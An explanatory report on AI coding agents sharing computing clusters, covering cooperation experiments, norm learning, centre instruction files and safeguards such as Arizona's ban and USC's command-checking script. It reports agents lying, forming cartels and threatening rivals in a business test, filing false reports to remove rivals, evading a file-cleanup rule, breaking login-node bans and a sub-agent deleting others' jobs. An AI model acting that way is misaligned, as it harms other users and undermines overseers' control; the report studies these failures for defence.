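A LessWrong post that shared the results raised the question of whether Mythos 5 had learned to cooperate as a side effect of other training or because Anthropic had trained it to. If its training included conflicts very similar to those in the experiment, the model might fall short of the 98% in an unfamiliar one, such as a dispute over GPUs.

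Training can change how agents treat each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left out that training and some business training for Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared.

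More training in cooperation also has a drawback, because an agent that defers too readily may abandon its user's task when another agent tells it to. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes training agents to work under other agents helped make them defer to other agents. If a student's agent finds a stranger's job on GPUs she thinks of as hers, she needs it to leave that job running without cancelling her own.

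## Whether agents can learn norms from experience and from each other

Developers can train a model to get along with other agents, but they can't train it on the customs of every cluster. An agent that hasn't been told a local norm could still learn it from its training text, observation of how others use the system, sanctions such as a killed process, or a stored record of past mistakes. So far, agents seem to learn best from their own failures, which doesn't help much when someone else experiences the failure.

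Agents probably learn the general rules, such as the ban on heavy computation on login nodes, from training text. The evidence is indirect, since logs rarely show where an agent learned something. Training text also can't settle thresholds that differ between centres, and it goes out of date. For example, a model that learned FASRC's 90-day limit for scratch files will keep using it after the December change until it reads the new limit.

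### Inferring a hidden norm

Researchers have tested the other ways of learning more directly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into simulated communities with arbitrary norms that the models couldn't have seen in training. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents on a grid laid out as a café or a shop, and has to run an errand such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community enforces one norm, for example that nobody may leave by a certain door. The newcomer can still break the norm, but everyone then sees a red X marking the violation, and the newcomer sees the same mark when others break it. After 200 steps, the newcomer runs new errands based on its current belief about the norm. It succeeds only if it completes the errand without breaking the norm.

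Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose to 90.7% when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm rather than from ignoring it. People reached 88%, but that figure takes the best of about four people on each norm, so it overstates how well a typical person does. The norms most like a cluster's are those about dividing a shared resource, such as who may take which seat, and Opus 5 did worst on these, at 30.3%.

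The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It watched others make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but changed its mind only after it was penalised itself. The set-up may exaggerate how little models learn from acceptable behaviour, because the model kept a permanent record of violations but could look back only ten steps at ordinary behaviour. Fine-tuning a small model on similar norms raised its success rate from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

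Real sanctions often come without an explanation. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied a group of agents that discuss exam questions and answer "No response." to a newcomer whose messages break a hidden norm, such as a rule that messages include a certain symbol. A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten discussions rarely learned the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. A separate step that edited its messages to fit the norm helped a lot.

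That step also made the newcomer copy habits that had nothing to do with the norm. In one case the norm was to include a single symbol, but the model concluded that every message also needed a second symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", all of which were quirks of individual group members. Newcomers kept copying even when it hurt their performance. When messages were limited to 200 words and group members opened with a sonnet, newcomers used up their space on poetry and did worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. Preschool children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

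Stronger models may be better at telling norms from habits. Li and colleagues gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit in eight tests that GPT-5.6 Sol had previously passed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, but the habit hurt its performance in two of the tests.

An agent on a cluster faces this problem whenever it reads a colleague's job script. A line that requests 64 gigabytes of memory could reflect what the program needs, a lab rule, or a guess someone made four years ago.

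### What an agent can see on a cluster

A real cluster gives an agent much less to learn from than these simulations do. The agent can list other people's jobs, but it can't see the jobs they decided not to submit. If a labmate holds back twenty runs in the week before a deadline, the queue looks the same as if she were on holiday. Even a model that is good at learning from acceptable behaviour would have trouble learning restraint from the queue.

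Successful use is easier to see, and copying it can make things worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for sharing a resource, some with selfish instructions and some with cooperative ones. They simulated 512 users who tended to switch to the model and instructions of anyone earning more. When the users shared resources in groups of four, total earnings were 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, earnings reached only 15%, and about four in five users had switched to selfish instructions. The imitators were simulated people choosing how to set up their agents, but the same thing could easily happen in a research lab when the student whose agent floods the queue finishes first and others ask for her settings.

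Sanctions on a cluster are also harder to interpret than a red X. When Linux kills a process, the agent often sees only the word "Killed", whether the process ran out of memory or an administrator stopped it for running in the wrong place. An agent that assumes the process ran out of memory may reduce the program's memory use and run it on the login node again. Arbiter, Utah's program for policing login nodes, explains its penalties only to the account holder.

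### A lake shared by five agents

Agents might also learn restraint on their own by thinking about the consequences of what they take. The best-known test of this is GovSim, a 2024 simulation. The models it tested are now long outdated, but researchers still build on its design.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, let five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches in private. The simulation then publishes the catches and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the lake's limit:

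next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

Suppose the lake is full, with 100 tons of fish. If each of the five agents catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so the group can repeat this every month. If one agent catches 30 tons while the others catch 10 each, only 30 tons remain, and the next month starts with 60. The lake can still refill if everyone then catches only 2 tons, because the remaining 50 double to 100.

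| Catch per agent | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone restrained | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The greedy agent | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The greedy agent gains, but the group catches 80 tons instead of 100. If the others respond by taking more too, the lake can collapse within a month or two.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times each on the lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. The arithmetic was the same in all three. GPT-4o kept the resource alive for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept it alive that long, and most of those destroyed it almost immediately. Without discussion, the better models overused the resource by 22%.

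The agents could also sometimes teach a newcomer. After four agents had fished together for three months, the researchers added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit. GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%, but in one of the runs that survived, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others discussed the catch with it. These discussions took place at a monthly meeting, which cluster users do not hold for their agents.

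#### "What if everyone did this?"

People often judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by warning each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that a shared resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource lasted four months longer on average.

The added sentence included the exact sustainable limit, so the improvement may have come as much from being given that number as from the moral reasoning. Many of the models were bad at calculating the limit, and those that could calculate it themselves tended to make the resource last longer.

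An agent on a cluster would have to find the limit itself. To work out what would happen if every agent polled the scheduler once a second, it could estimate the number of agents from the list of users. It would also need to know how many requests the scheduler can handle, which centres seldom publish. Asking the question should still help in extreme cases, such as polling 30 times a second.

### Newer models share well until there isn't enough

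Later models do better when the resource is plentiful. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), a replication of GovSim, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4-turbo. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested a similar game with four equal agents. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o each preserved the resource in all five runs, and the smaller o4-mini did so in two of five.

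Borah's game makes restraint easier than GovSim does, because it also gives each agent a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking one more unit earns an agent 1 point but reduces its share of the remainder by 0.75 points, so the temptation is small. Even so, cooperation often broke down when one agent could act last and take everything the others had left. In that setting, the pool collapsed in every run with GPT-5 but survived in every run with the older GPT-4o.

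Agents have more trouble when resources are scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 by having four copies of each model share an energy reserve without communicating. They told each agent that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply. All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow as fast as the agents needed.

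In the scarcest condition, the agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from a reserve that could regrow by at most 9.17. They could have covered the gap of about a sixth by switching off some flexible uses. Instead, across the three models, they asked for an average of about 11.1 kilowatt-hours a round in the first half of the run and ran the reserve down. The researchers calculated that even agents who cared only about their own supply would have kept the reserve healthy if they gave enough weight to later rounds.

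Letting agents make their own rules doesn't solve this either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a GovSim-style fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. Across eight models, when fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. When the lake could only just feed everyone, the share was 5% with or without laws.

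Agents that can't talk to each other may do better if they reason differently. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of instructions in GovSim. Under one, each agent predicted what the others would do. Under the other, each agent worked out a fair division from the situation they could all see, then took its own share. The total catch was 207 with prediction and 400 with fair division. Agents on a cluster, though, don't all see the same situation and have no numbered roles.

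Most of these tests used small, cheap models, so they may understate what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do. But they suggest that an agent's good behaviour on a quiet cluster is weak evidence of how it will behave in the week before a conference deadline, when the norm of leaving room for others matters most.

### Harm that sends no signal

In GovSim, an agent that overfishes finds fewer fish in the lake the next month, and the other agents can see how much it caught. On a cluster, an agent usually can't see the effect of its overuse, and others usually can't see how much it used. Suppose an agent's file search ties up the metadata server for one minute while 200 people are working. Together they may lose more than three hours, but the agent gets the lines it was looking for and no error message, so the search looks successful. A minute later the server is back to normal, and the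 agent finds no sign of the delay.

An agent may notice if its commands slow down, but it can't easily tell whether it or somebody else caused the delay. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* recommends that file systems send overloaded users a signal that an agent can act on by combining or postponing its requests instead of retrying them. It is hard to tell which agent should get the signal, because every command runs as a new process and one person may run several agents under the same account.

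Agents learn much better from their own failed jobs. After a job ran out of memory, agents at Harvard resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. The scheduler had stopped the agent's job and recorded the reason, and the agent needed the job to succeed.

However, learning only from failures of this kind can teach an agent to be inconsiderate. Suppose a job needs 20 gigabytes of memory. If the agent requests 16, the job fails and the agent learns that 16 was too little. If it then requests 64, the job succeeds, but 44 gigabytes sit idle and nobody else can use them. Because this waste mainly hurts other people, an agent that learns by trial and error will drift towards asking for too much. The Harvard study doesn't report how far agents raised their requests. Slurm can record how much memory a finished job actually used, so an agent could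 correct its requests, but only if something prompts it to look.

### What agents forget between sessions

Even when agents learn a lesson, they often lose it when the session ends. Of the Harvard agent users who had failed jobs, 57% had a job fail in the same way on at least two separate occasions. The repeats came a median of 9.1 hours apart, and 46% fell on a different calendar day. The study's explanation is that a new session starts without the record of earlier failures.

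The 57% figure probably makes agents look more forgetful than they are. These users ran thousands of jobs each on average, so many of them would have had a repeated failure even with a fairly good memory. The study gives no equivalent figure for people, who also forget things overnight. Still, the contrast with the 3% suggests that agents fail to retain lessons more than they fail to understand them.

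Lessons carry over even less well between users. More than 2.1 million jobs in the study used the same applications as other people's jobs, and about 88,600 used a script with the same specific name as someone else's. If a library has to be built in a particular way on that cluster, every user's agent may have to find this out separately, wasting the cluster's resources on the same mistake once per user instead of once in total.

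### One report that corrects every later session

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, uses a shared file to pass lessons between Claude sessions on its cluster. If Claude does something that other users should be protected from, such as trying to train on the login node or installing packages in the wrong place, the user reports it to a named contact over Slack. The centre then updates the file so that later sessions can avoid the same mistake.

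This avoids several of the problems above. A person notices the harm, so the agent doesn't have to, and the next user's agent gets the lesson without making the mistake first. It also turns an unwritten norm into an instruction, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best in NormGym when norms were given as instructions. The centre hasn't published figures on whether mistakes became rarer, so the main reason to think the method works is that it is plausible.

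The lessons also have to reach the agent. Each user of the centre's cluster has to add an alias to their shell settings, a shortcut that makes typing `claude` also load the shared rules file. Without it, Claude starts with no information about the cluster. Shell scripts normally ignore aliases, so an agent launched by a script could miss the rules even if its user had set up the alias correctly. An agent can also break a rule it has loaded, as the one in Dublin probably did.

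Lessons can also become outdated. The troubleshooting section of the centre's own guide refers users to Step 3 to set up the alias, but those instructions are in Step 4, perhaps because somebody added a step and forgot to update the reference. That mistake is harmless, since a person would find the right command in seconds. An outdated entry in a lessons file could do more damage, because every agent that loads the file may act on it. If someone writes "avoid the GPU partition, jobs hang" during a bad week in March, agents could still be crowding into the other partitions in June.

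Some lessons are wrong from the start. The Harvard paper points out that the same error message can have different causes, so a fix that worked for one job may be useless or harmful for another. It recommends recording each lesson's source and conditions, and rechecking old lessons as the cluster changes. It also warns that lessons shared beyond one user may reveal unpublished ideas or passwords.

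At the Center for AI Safety, reports go through a person before they are filed. Operators of a larger cluster might want to let agents file reports themselves, which would be risky. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules in three simulated settings, where any report got the accused agent removed. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. In two of the settings, where agents competed for users, these agents filed false reports to get rid of rivals, and well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as badly behaved ones. In the third, a shared fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, since overfishing by others left fewer fish for them too. Scoring each agent's reliability over time and penalising repeated false reports more heavily made the system much harder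 to abuse.

A lessons file also contains only the mistakes that somebody notices. A user will probably see her agent start a training run on the login node, but she won't see its search slow down the file system for 200 other users. An administrator would have to trace the slowdown to that search and write the lesson down.

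## Purdue's instruction files and other attempts to write the norms down

A lessons file grows only when somebody notices a mistake. Purdue University's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing (RCAC) tries to give agents the rules before they run their first command. Each of its clusters has a directory, `/etc/agents.d`, of context files, which contain text instructions for a harness to load into the agent's input at the start of a session.

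Lentner (2026), in *Hello Computer*, argues that the computing centre should write these rules, rather than the researcher or the software vendor. The centre can define terms such as "partition" and "quota" once, for every agent that works there. Lentner's working hypothesis is that agents are "mostly harmless" if the centre shapes the information they work from.

### What Purdue tells agents

RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)* shows the files for Gautschi, one of Purdue's clusters. A script generates five topic files from Gautschi's configuration file and joins them into one `AGENTS.md` of roughly 200 lines. Each cluster gets its own version, so an agent reads only about the partitions and storage of the cluster it is using.

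RCAC designed its rules to combine a fact, the correct command or path, an explicit prohibition and a reason. For login nodes, it tells agents that many people share them and that they are for editing, compiling, submitting jobs and light processing. Agents must submit anything large, long or parallel to Slurm, because heavy work there "degrades the system for everyone". Other instructions include:

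- Keep code in the home directory and job data on scratch storage, which the system clears of files after 60 days without use.
- Get software through the cluster's module system, and check that a module exists before using its name.
- Give every job an account, a partition and a realistic time limit.
- Ask the user before deleting folders or cancelling jobs in bulk, and never cancel jobs the user doesn't own.

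The time limit matters because an agent can start a job and lose track of it. Gautschi's main partition allows jobs of up to two weeks, so a forgotten job with a three-hour limit does far less harm than one with the maximum. But the agent has to judge what is "realistic", and one that always asked for two weeks would still satisfy the requirement to set a limit.

The rule on cancelling jobs has a similar gap, because it doesn't stop agents that share an account from cancelling each other's jobs. The requirement to confirm bulk cancellations would help more, provided the agent notices that its command covers a hundred jobs.

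Some instructions are so specific that they probably correct mistakes agents have made. RCAC tells agents that Gautschi has no partition called `a10`, and that `standby` is a service level, not an account. It also tells them that touching a file's metadata won't save it from the scratch cleanup. An agent that knows this has less reason to try the trick that Harvard's researchers saw than one that has only been told not to.

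Written rules can also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a line worded as a command still works as one after the facts behind it have changed. RCAC limits this problem by leaving quotas out of its instruction files and telling agents to look them up with `myquota`. It also revises the files, and the version in RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gautschi* recommends a different Python module than the earlier version did.

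Neither version sets a polling interval. Both list `squeue` as a common command, and the closest rule is a warning against retry loops. RCAC asks human users, on its *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* page, not to stress the file system with "runaway metadata operations", but the agents' files omit this. An agent could load all of Purdue's instructions without learning two of the norms that agents at Harvard strained most.

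### How the files reach an agent

RCAC's *Shared Context* explains that no harness reads `/etc/agents.d` by itself, although Lentner's slides describe the files as something every agent on the cluster inherits. Each user has to connect it once on every cluster, because Purdue's clusters don't share home directories. Claude Code needs a line that imports the file, and Codex needs a link to it. Codex reads only one global instruction file, so a user who already has one must decide whether to replace it.

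A student who uses two harnesses on three clusters therefore has six connections to set up. Those who skip this step are probably often new users who haven't read the manual either, and their agents need the file most.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) collected the written AI policies of 102 open-source communities and found that some were in places that an agent working on the code couldn't reach, such as project websites.

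Once the file is connected, the agent receives it as instructions. Claude Code places its context file directly after the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), with a note that the agent must follow the file exactly. Codex also labels the text as instructions.

RCAC once tried to go further by publishing permission settings for each harness, which it described as enforced on its clusters. *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that RCAC withdrew the settings after testing because users install their own harnesses, which a system-wide file doesn't reliably control. Users now have to set the permissions themselves.

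RCAC holds users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself", and staff may stop a disruptive agent without notice. Its *Best Practices & Limitations* adds that users shouldn't let an agent submit jobs unattended.

This gives users a good reason to watch their agents, but watching closely is hard. At the rate measured at Harvard, an agent runs more than 200 commands an hour. NERSC warns that when people have to approve too many routine actions, approval requests stop working as a safety signal.

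RCAC's compromise is to give agents more freedom in research, such as exploring a dataset, and to review every command in operations, such as deleting data or cancelling jobs. It reasons that mistakes in research usually do little harm. That may be true for the user, but exploring a dataset can involve searching through a million files, which burdens other people on the system.

### Where five centres draw the line on login nodes

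Other centres have written their own versions of the login-node rule for agents. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), allows light use of login nodes and directs heavy commands through a wrapper called `qcmd`, which submits a single command as a batch job and waits for it to finish. An agent can move a build off the login node just by putting `qcmd` and a project code in front of the build command.

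The Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison uses a different test. An agent must not run a command directly on the Access Point, CHTC's equivalent of a login node, if that command would normally belong in a job. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, focuses on what can go wrong and doesn't list permitted work. Purdue's advice on compiling and testing comes from RCAC's *On the Cluster (Login Nodes)*.

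| Centre | What an agent may run on the login node | What it may not run there |
|---|---|---|
| RCAC (Purdue) | Modest compiling, tests on tiny inputs | Large, long or parallel work |
| NSF NCAR | Small serial scripts, short builds | Long compilations, test suites, large downloads, model runs |
| CHTC (Wisconsin) | Help with preparing and troubleshooting jobs | Anything that would normally be a job |
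| NERSC | Small programs, for example for debugging | Long or resource-intensive jobs |
| LUMI | Not specified, but preferably no more than one agent | Disruptive processes, which staff may terminate |

Suppose an agent on a login node wants to run a two-minute test suite. At NCAR it should use `qcmd`, because NCAR lists test suites as heavy work. At NERSC it can probably run the tests on the login node. In Wisconsin the answer depends on whether people there would normally submit a test suite like that as a job, which a newcomer can't know. At Harvard's Kempner Institute, the agent shouldn't be on the login node at all.

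General training could not supply the right answer, because the answer varies by cluster. A model that had memorised all these guides would still have to check which cluster it was on and whether the rule had changed. Submitting everything as a job would be safe, but the user would then wait in a queue for every two-minute test, and the scheduler would have many more small jobs to handle.

Software projects differ in much the same way. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects. Only 12 of the rules resembled one from another project, although the comparison relied on shared words and would miss equivalent rules that were worded differently. Some rules conflict. Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a code change, while Flask prohibits one.

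NCAR has also written down the norm against broad file searches, which Harvard's slides for new users left out. Its sample context file names the shared directories that an agent must never search from, explains that such searches slow the file system for everyone, and suggests a more efficient search command for Lustre. Agents may search inside the user's own folders if they limit the depth. A depth limit doesn't help much when one folder holds a million images, so in that case agents have to rely on a more general instruction to narrow the search or ask when unsure.

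None of the five centres tells agents when to leave GPUs free for other people. That norm is hard to put in a fixed file because it depends on who is waiting and why.

### Rewriting "do not hammer the scheduler"

The norm against frequent polling is easier to write down, but most centres leave it vague. LUMI's published guide warns that agents may "aggressively query Slurm" but doesn't define "aggressively", and CHTC prohibits polling in "tight loops". A draft version of LUMI's *AI agent guide* is more precise and bans polling at intervals of seconds rather than minutes. It also says that LUMI has blocked users for overloading Slurm or other services, and restored their access only once they could prove they had corrected their tools.

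A centre could turn the norm into an instruction like this:

> Query Slurm at most once every five minutes in total, counting `squeue`, `sacct`, `scontrol` and any scripts you start. Frequent queries can stop the scheduler for everyone. If the next step is ready, submit it now with `--dependency=afterok:JOBID` instead of waiting. Exception: you may check each new job once, a minute after submitting it.

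The threshold prevents an agent from deciding for itself what counts as considerate. *Some examples of stupid things to do on LUMI* warns against `watch squeue --me`, which looks harmless but queries the scheduler every two seconds. Over a ten-hour job, that makes 18,000 queries, compared with 120 at one query every five minutes. The words "in total" mean that the limit covers all of an agent's scripts together, not each one separately.

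Listing the commands stops an agent from switching to `sacct` when `squeue` is banned. No list is complete, but an agent that knows why the limit exists can work out that it also applies to a Python library that queries Slurm internally.

Without the alternative command, an agent with more work to do has to either break the rule or sit idle. The `--dependency` option makes Slurm start the next job when the first one succeeds, so nobody has to check. This works only if the agent can prepare the next step in advance. If it has to read the results before deciding what to do, something like the script in Dublin needs to wake it.

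The exception is for catching jobs that crash within seconds because of a typo. An agent that had to wait five minutes to discover each typo would have a strong incentive to ignore the rule. The exception allows one check per job, so an agent that submits 20 short jobs in an hour gets only 20 extra queries.

An agent can check its own compliance by recording the time of each query, but it can't see what the user's other agents are doing. Five agents that each follow the instruction will together query Slurm five times as often as the centre intended.

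### Do agents follow written instructions?

No computing centre seems to have published figures from before and after it gave agents such a file. RCAC's *Agentic AI* describes Purdue's files as prototypes. Since RCAC logs activity on its systems and has a separate file for each cluster, it could add a polling rule to one cluster's file and compare the number of queries there with the number on another cluster. For now, the best evidence comes from software projects, whose context files mostly contain rules about code.

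Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 instructions from real context files against the code changes agents then made. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

Those figures are rough. More than a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant code change, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. The researchers also used a language model to write the programs that checked compliance, and only 71.3% of a sample of those programs checked it correctly, so some instructions that agents appeared never to follow may have had a faulty checker.

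The study also had to exclude instructions that leave no trace in the code, such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code for errors). Most cluster norms are of this kind. For example, a finished program doesn't show whether the agent trained it on a login node.

Dang and colleagues came closer to the cluster problem because they recorded what agents did while they worked as well as the final code. Across 500 tasks, agents built on four models broke 43.1% of the rules that applied, and about half of the violations happened before the agents packaged their work for submission. The researchers had told the agents where to find the rules and to read them before starting, but the agents looked for them in only 28.9% of runs.

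When the researchers put all the rules in one local file, compliance rose by an average of 8.75%, but agents still broke more than a third of the applicable rules. Failing to find the rules therefore explains some of the violations, but apparently not most of them. The tests included lighter models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the strongest agents may do better.

#### File length and session length

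*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether Claude Code is more likely to overlook a rule in a long context file, a concern that leads many developers to keep theirs short. The test used a trivial rule that every function (a named block of code) must begin with a particular comment. Claude Code followed it 60.0% of the time with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule's position in the file made no detectable difference either. Purdue's file is well within the tested range, so its length is probably not a problem.

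The number of functions an agent had already written mattered more. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that starts with an 80% chance of following the rule would have about a 69% chance after ten more functions and 56% after twenty. The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came within the first few functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan also found the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

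Ignorance can't explain most of these lapses, because the rule was simple and in the agent's input. Even in sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, 28% of its functions broke it. The agent in Dublin probably had the login-node ban in writing too, and may have failed in the same way.

AI agents may stop obeying prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models both kinds of formatting rule near the start of a simulated server-debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Two of the other three models with data on individual rules showed a similar gap, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. Repeating the rules during the session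 restored compliance.

Most cluster rules are prohibitions, so this finding is worrying if it carries over from instructions about bullet points to rules about login nodes, which nobody has tested. It suggests that centres should pair "do not train on the login node" with "submit every training run with `sbatch`", as Purdue already does to some extent. There is also some separate evidence for naming the right tool. Voria and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents used tools named in a context file far more often than tools it didn't name.

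In very long sessions, the rule can disappear altogether. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can hold, the harness often replaces the older part with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that these summaries can keep the state of the task but drop the standing rules, and that agents then do things they had reliably refused to do before. A harness could prevent this by reloading the context file after each summary.

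### An earlier rule file for machines

Website owners have relied on a similar file since 1994. A site's `robots.txt` lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should not fetch, and some sites add a line asking crawlers to wait a set number of seconds between requests. The file can't enforce these requests, so it works only if the people who run crawlers choose to respect it. Website owners often can't tell who runs a crawler, but every agent on a cluster works under somebody's account, which the computing centre can suspend.

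## Arizona's ban, USC's safety layer and automatic process limits

Suspending an account punishes the user only after the damage is done, so several computing centres now try to stop agents earlier. The University of Arizona prohibits agents that work unattended. The University of Southern California (USC) checks each command before an agent can run it. MIT's computer science laboratory and Boston University run scripts that kill processes on login nodes. None of them seems to have published figures on how well its method works, so comparing the methods mostly means considering how each would handle particular cases.

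### What Arizona allows and prohibits

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* defines agents by what the software can do. A coding assistant that suggests changes isn't an agent, but it becomes one when the user lets it run commands or submit jobs by itself. The policy prohibits "autonomous workflows", in which an agent keeps acting until it reaches a goal, without a person approving each action.

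Arizona's *Agentic AI* page sorts the common uses as follows:

| Use of AI | Arizona's rule |
|---|---|
| Traditional machine learning and deep learning | Permitted |
| Running language models and chatbots | Permitted |
| Coding assistant that suggests or edits code under supervision | Permitted |
| Agent that runs commands the user has reviewed and approved | Permitted with restrictions |
| Agent that submits or operates jobs independently | Prohibited |
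| Unattended agent in control of commands, files or computing resources | Prohibited |
| Autonomous workflows that repeat until they reach a goal | Prohibited |
| Starting or running subagents autonomously | Prohibited |
| Heavy agent activity on login nodes | Prohibited |
| Destructive or high-impact operations without supervision | Prohibited |

The agent in Dublin would have broken Arizona's policy with its first experiment. The policy's first example of a prohibited workflow is an AI system that "modifies code, executes it, evaluates the results, and repeats the process", which is almost exactly what the agent did for ten weeks. Arizona bans this workflow whether or not an agent does any harm, so the policy would apply even though the Dublin agent used its cluster lightly and, apart from the login-node attempts, there is no sign that it bothered anyone.

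The university also doesn't count safeguards that exist only in instructions, so a user can't satisfy the oversight requirement by writing "ask before deleting anything" in the prompt. This seems right, since agents often break written rules.

Arizona gives two main reasons for the policy. Agents can do things the researcher didn't intend, such as starting large numbers of processes or deleting data. Their behaviour is also "probabilistic and difficult to reconstruct after an incident", so the policy obliges researchers to help with investigations. Anthropic had trouble reconstructing the actions of the sub-agent that deleted other people's jobs. But a centre could also respond by requiring better logs.

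The rules are less clear about what a user has to approve. The *Agentic AI* page requires explicit approval before an agent runs system commands, which on a literal reading includes every `ls`. The full policy's list of responsibilities requires it for commands that affect jobs, processes, data, permissions or system resources. The difference matters because agents run so many commands. Ross (2026), an administrator at Wisconsin's CHTC, says in the talk *YOL-No* that users who have to approve every command tend to get tired after a run of prompts for harmless ones and tell the agent to do whatever it wants. Requiring too many approvals could therefore lead to the unattended agents that the rule was meant to prevent.

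Arizona's staff may stop anything that looks like an unsupervised agent before they know what the user intended, and they contact the user afterwards when practical. The policy doesn't specify how staff would recognise such an agent. A command every 17 seconds at four in the morning would strongly suggest one, but on a weekday afternoon the logs may look the same whether the user is reading every command or is away.

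### How USC checks each command

USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a different approach on Discovery and Endeavour, the clusters of USC's Center for Advanced Research Computing. Users may run Claude Code and Codex there, including on the login nodes. They don't have to set anything up, because the centre has already installed a safety layer with three parts:

1. A context file tells the agent about storage, quotas, software, Slurm and the difference between login and compute nodes. USC treats this part as guidance that an agent may fail to follow.
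2. A fixed set of permissions refuses some actions outright, such as reading the user's private SSH keys or writing to system files. Other actions need the user's confirmation, and she can't turn the prompts off.
3. A script called `precheck.sh` reads each shell command or file action that the agent proposes, before it runs. The script blocks the action, asks the user or lets it through, and records the answer in a log.

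The script can take account of things that a fixed list can't, such as which machine the agent is on and whose files a command would affect. On a login node, it works roughly like this:

| What the agent proposes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Starting a training run with `torchrun`, a parallel program with `mpirun`, or a Jupyter server | The script blocks it and tells the agent to move the work into a Slurm allocation |
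| Running `python script.py` | The user has to confirm |
| Submitting a job with `sbatch` | The user sees the job script and has to confirm |
| Publishing code with `git push` | The user has to confirm |
| Editing files, or routine `git` and `module` commands | It runs without interruption |
| A destructive command aimed at another group's project folder | The script blocks it, even where file permissions would allow it |

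The first row does the same job as the wrapper in Dublin and also gives the agent an alternative. USC doesn't need to find out why an agent was about to train on the login node, because an agent that didn't know the rule learns it in time to follow it, and one that knowingly ignored it is stopped.

There may also be agents in between, which know the rule but have the wrong habits. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, a report on the year's main supercomputing conference, suggests that developers trained these models on records of people working on laptops and in virtual machines that nobody else was using. Lockwood gives no evidence from training data, but if the explanation is right, an agent could have read many manuals that ban computing on login nodes and still run `python train.py` on one.

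A plain `python` command could be a quick test or a long training run, so USC leaves the decision to the user. This works if the user knows the norm, but a new student may well press "yes" because she knows no more about login nodes than the agent does.

Confirming each job, as USC requires, is much less work than following Arizona's rule, at least for some projects. The Dublin agent submitted about 150 jobs in ten weeks, or roughly two a day, and a supervisor could easily check that many. In Arizona, the supervisor would also have needed to approve the agent's commands between jobs. But an agent that submits fifty short trial jobs in an afternoon would produce fifty prompts at USC, and the user may stop reading them partway through.

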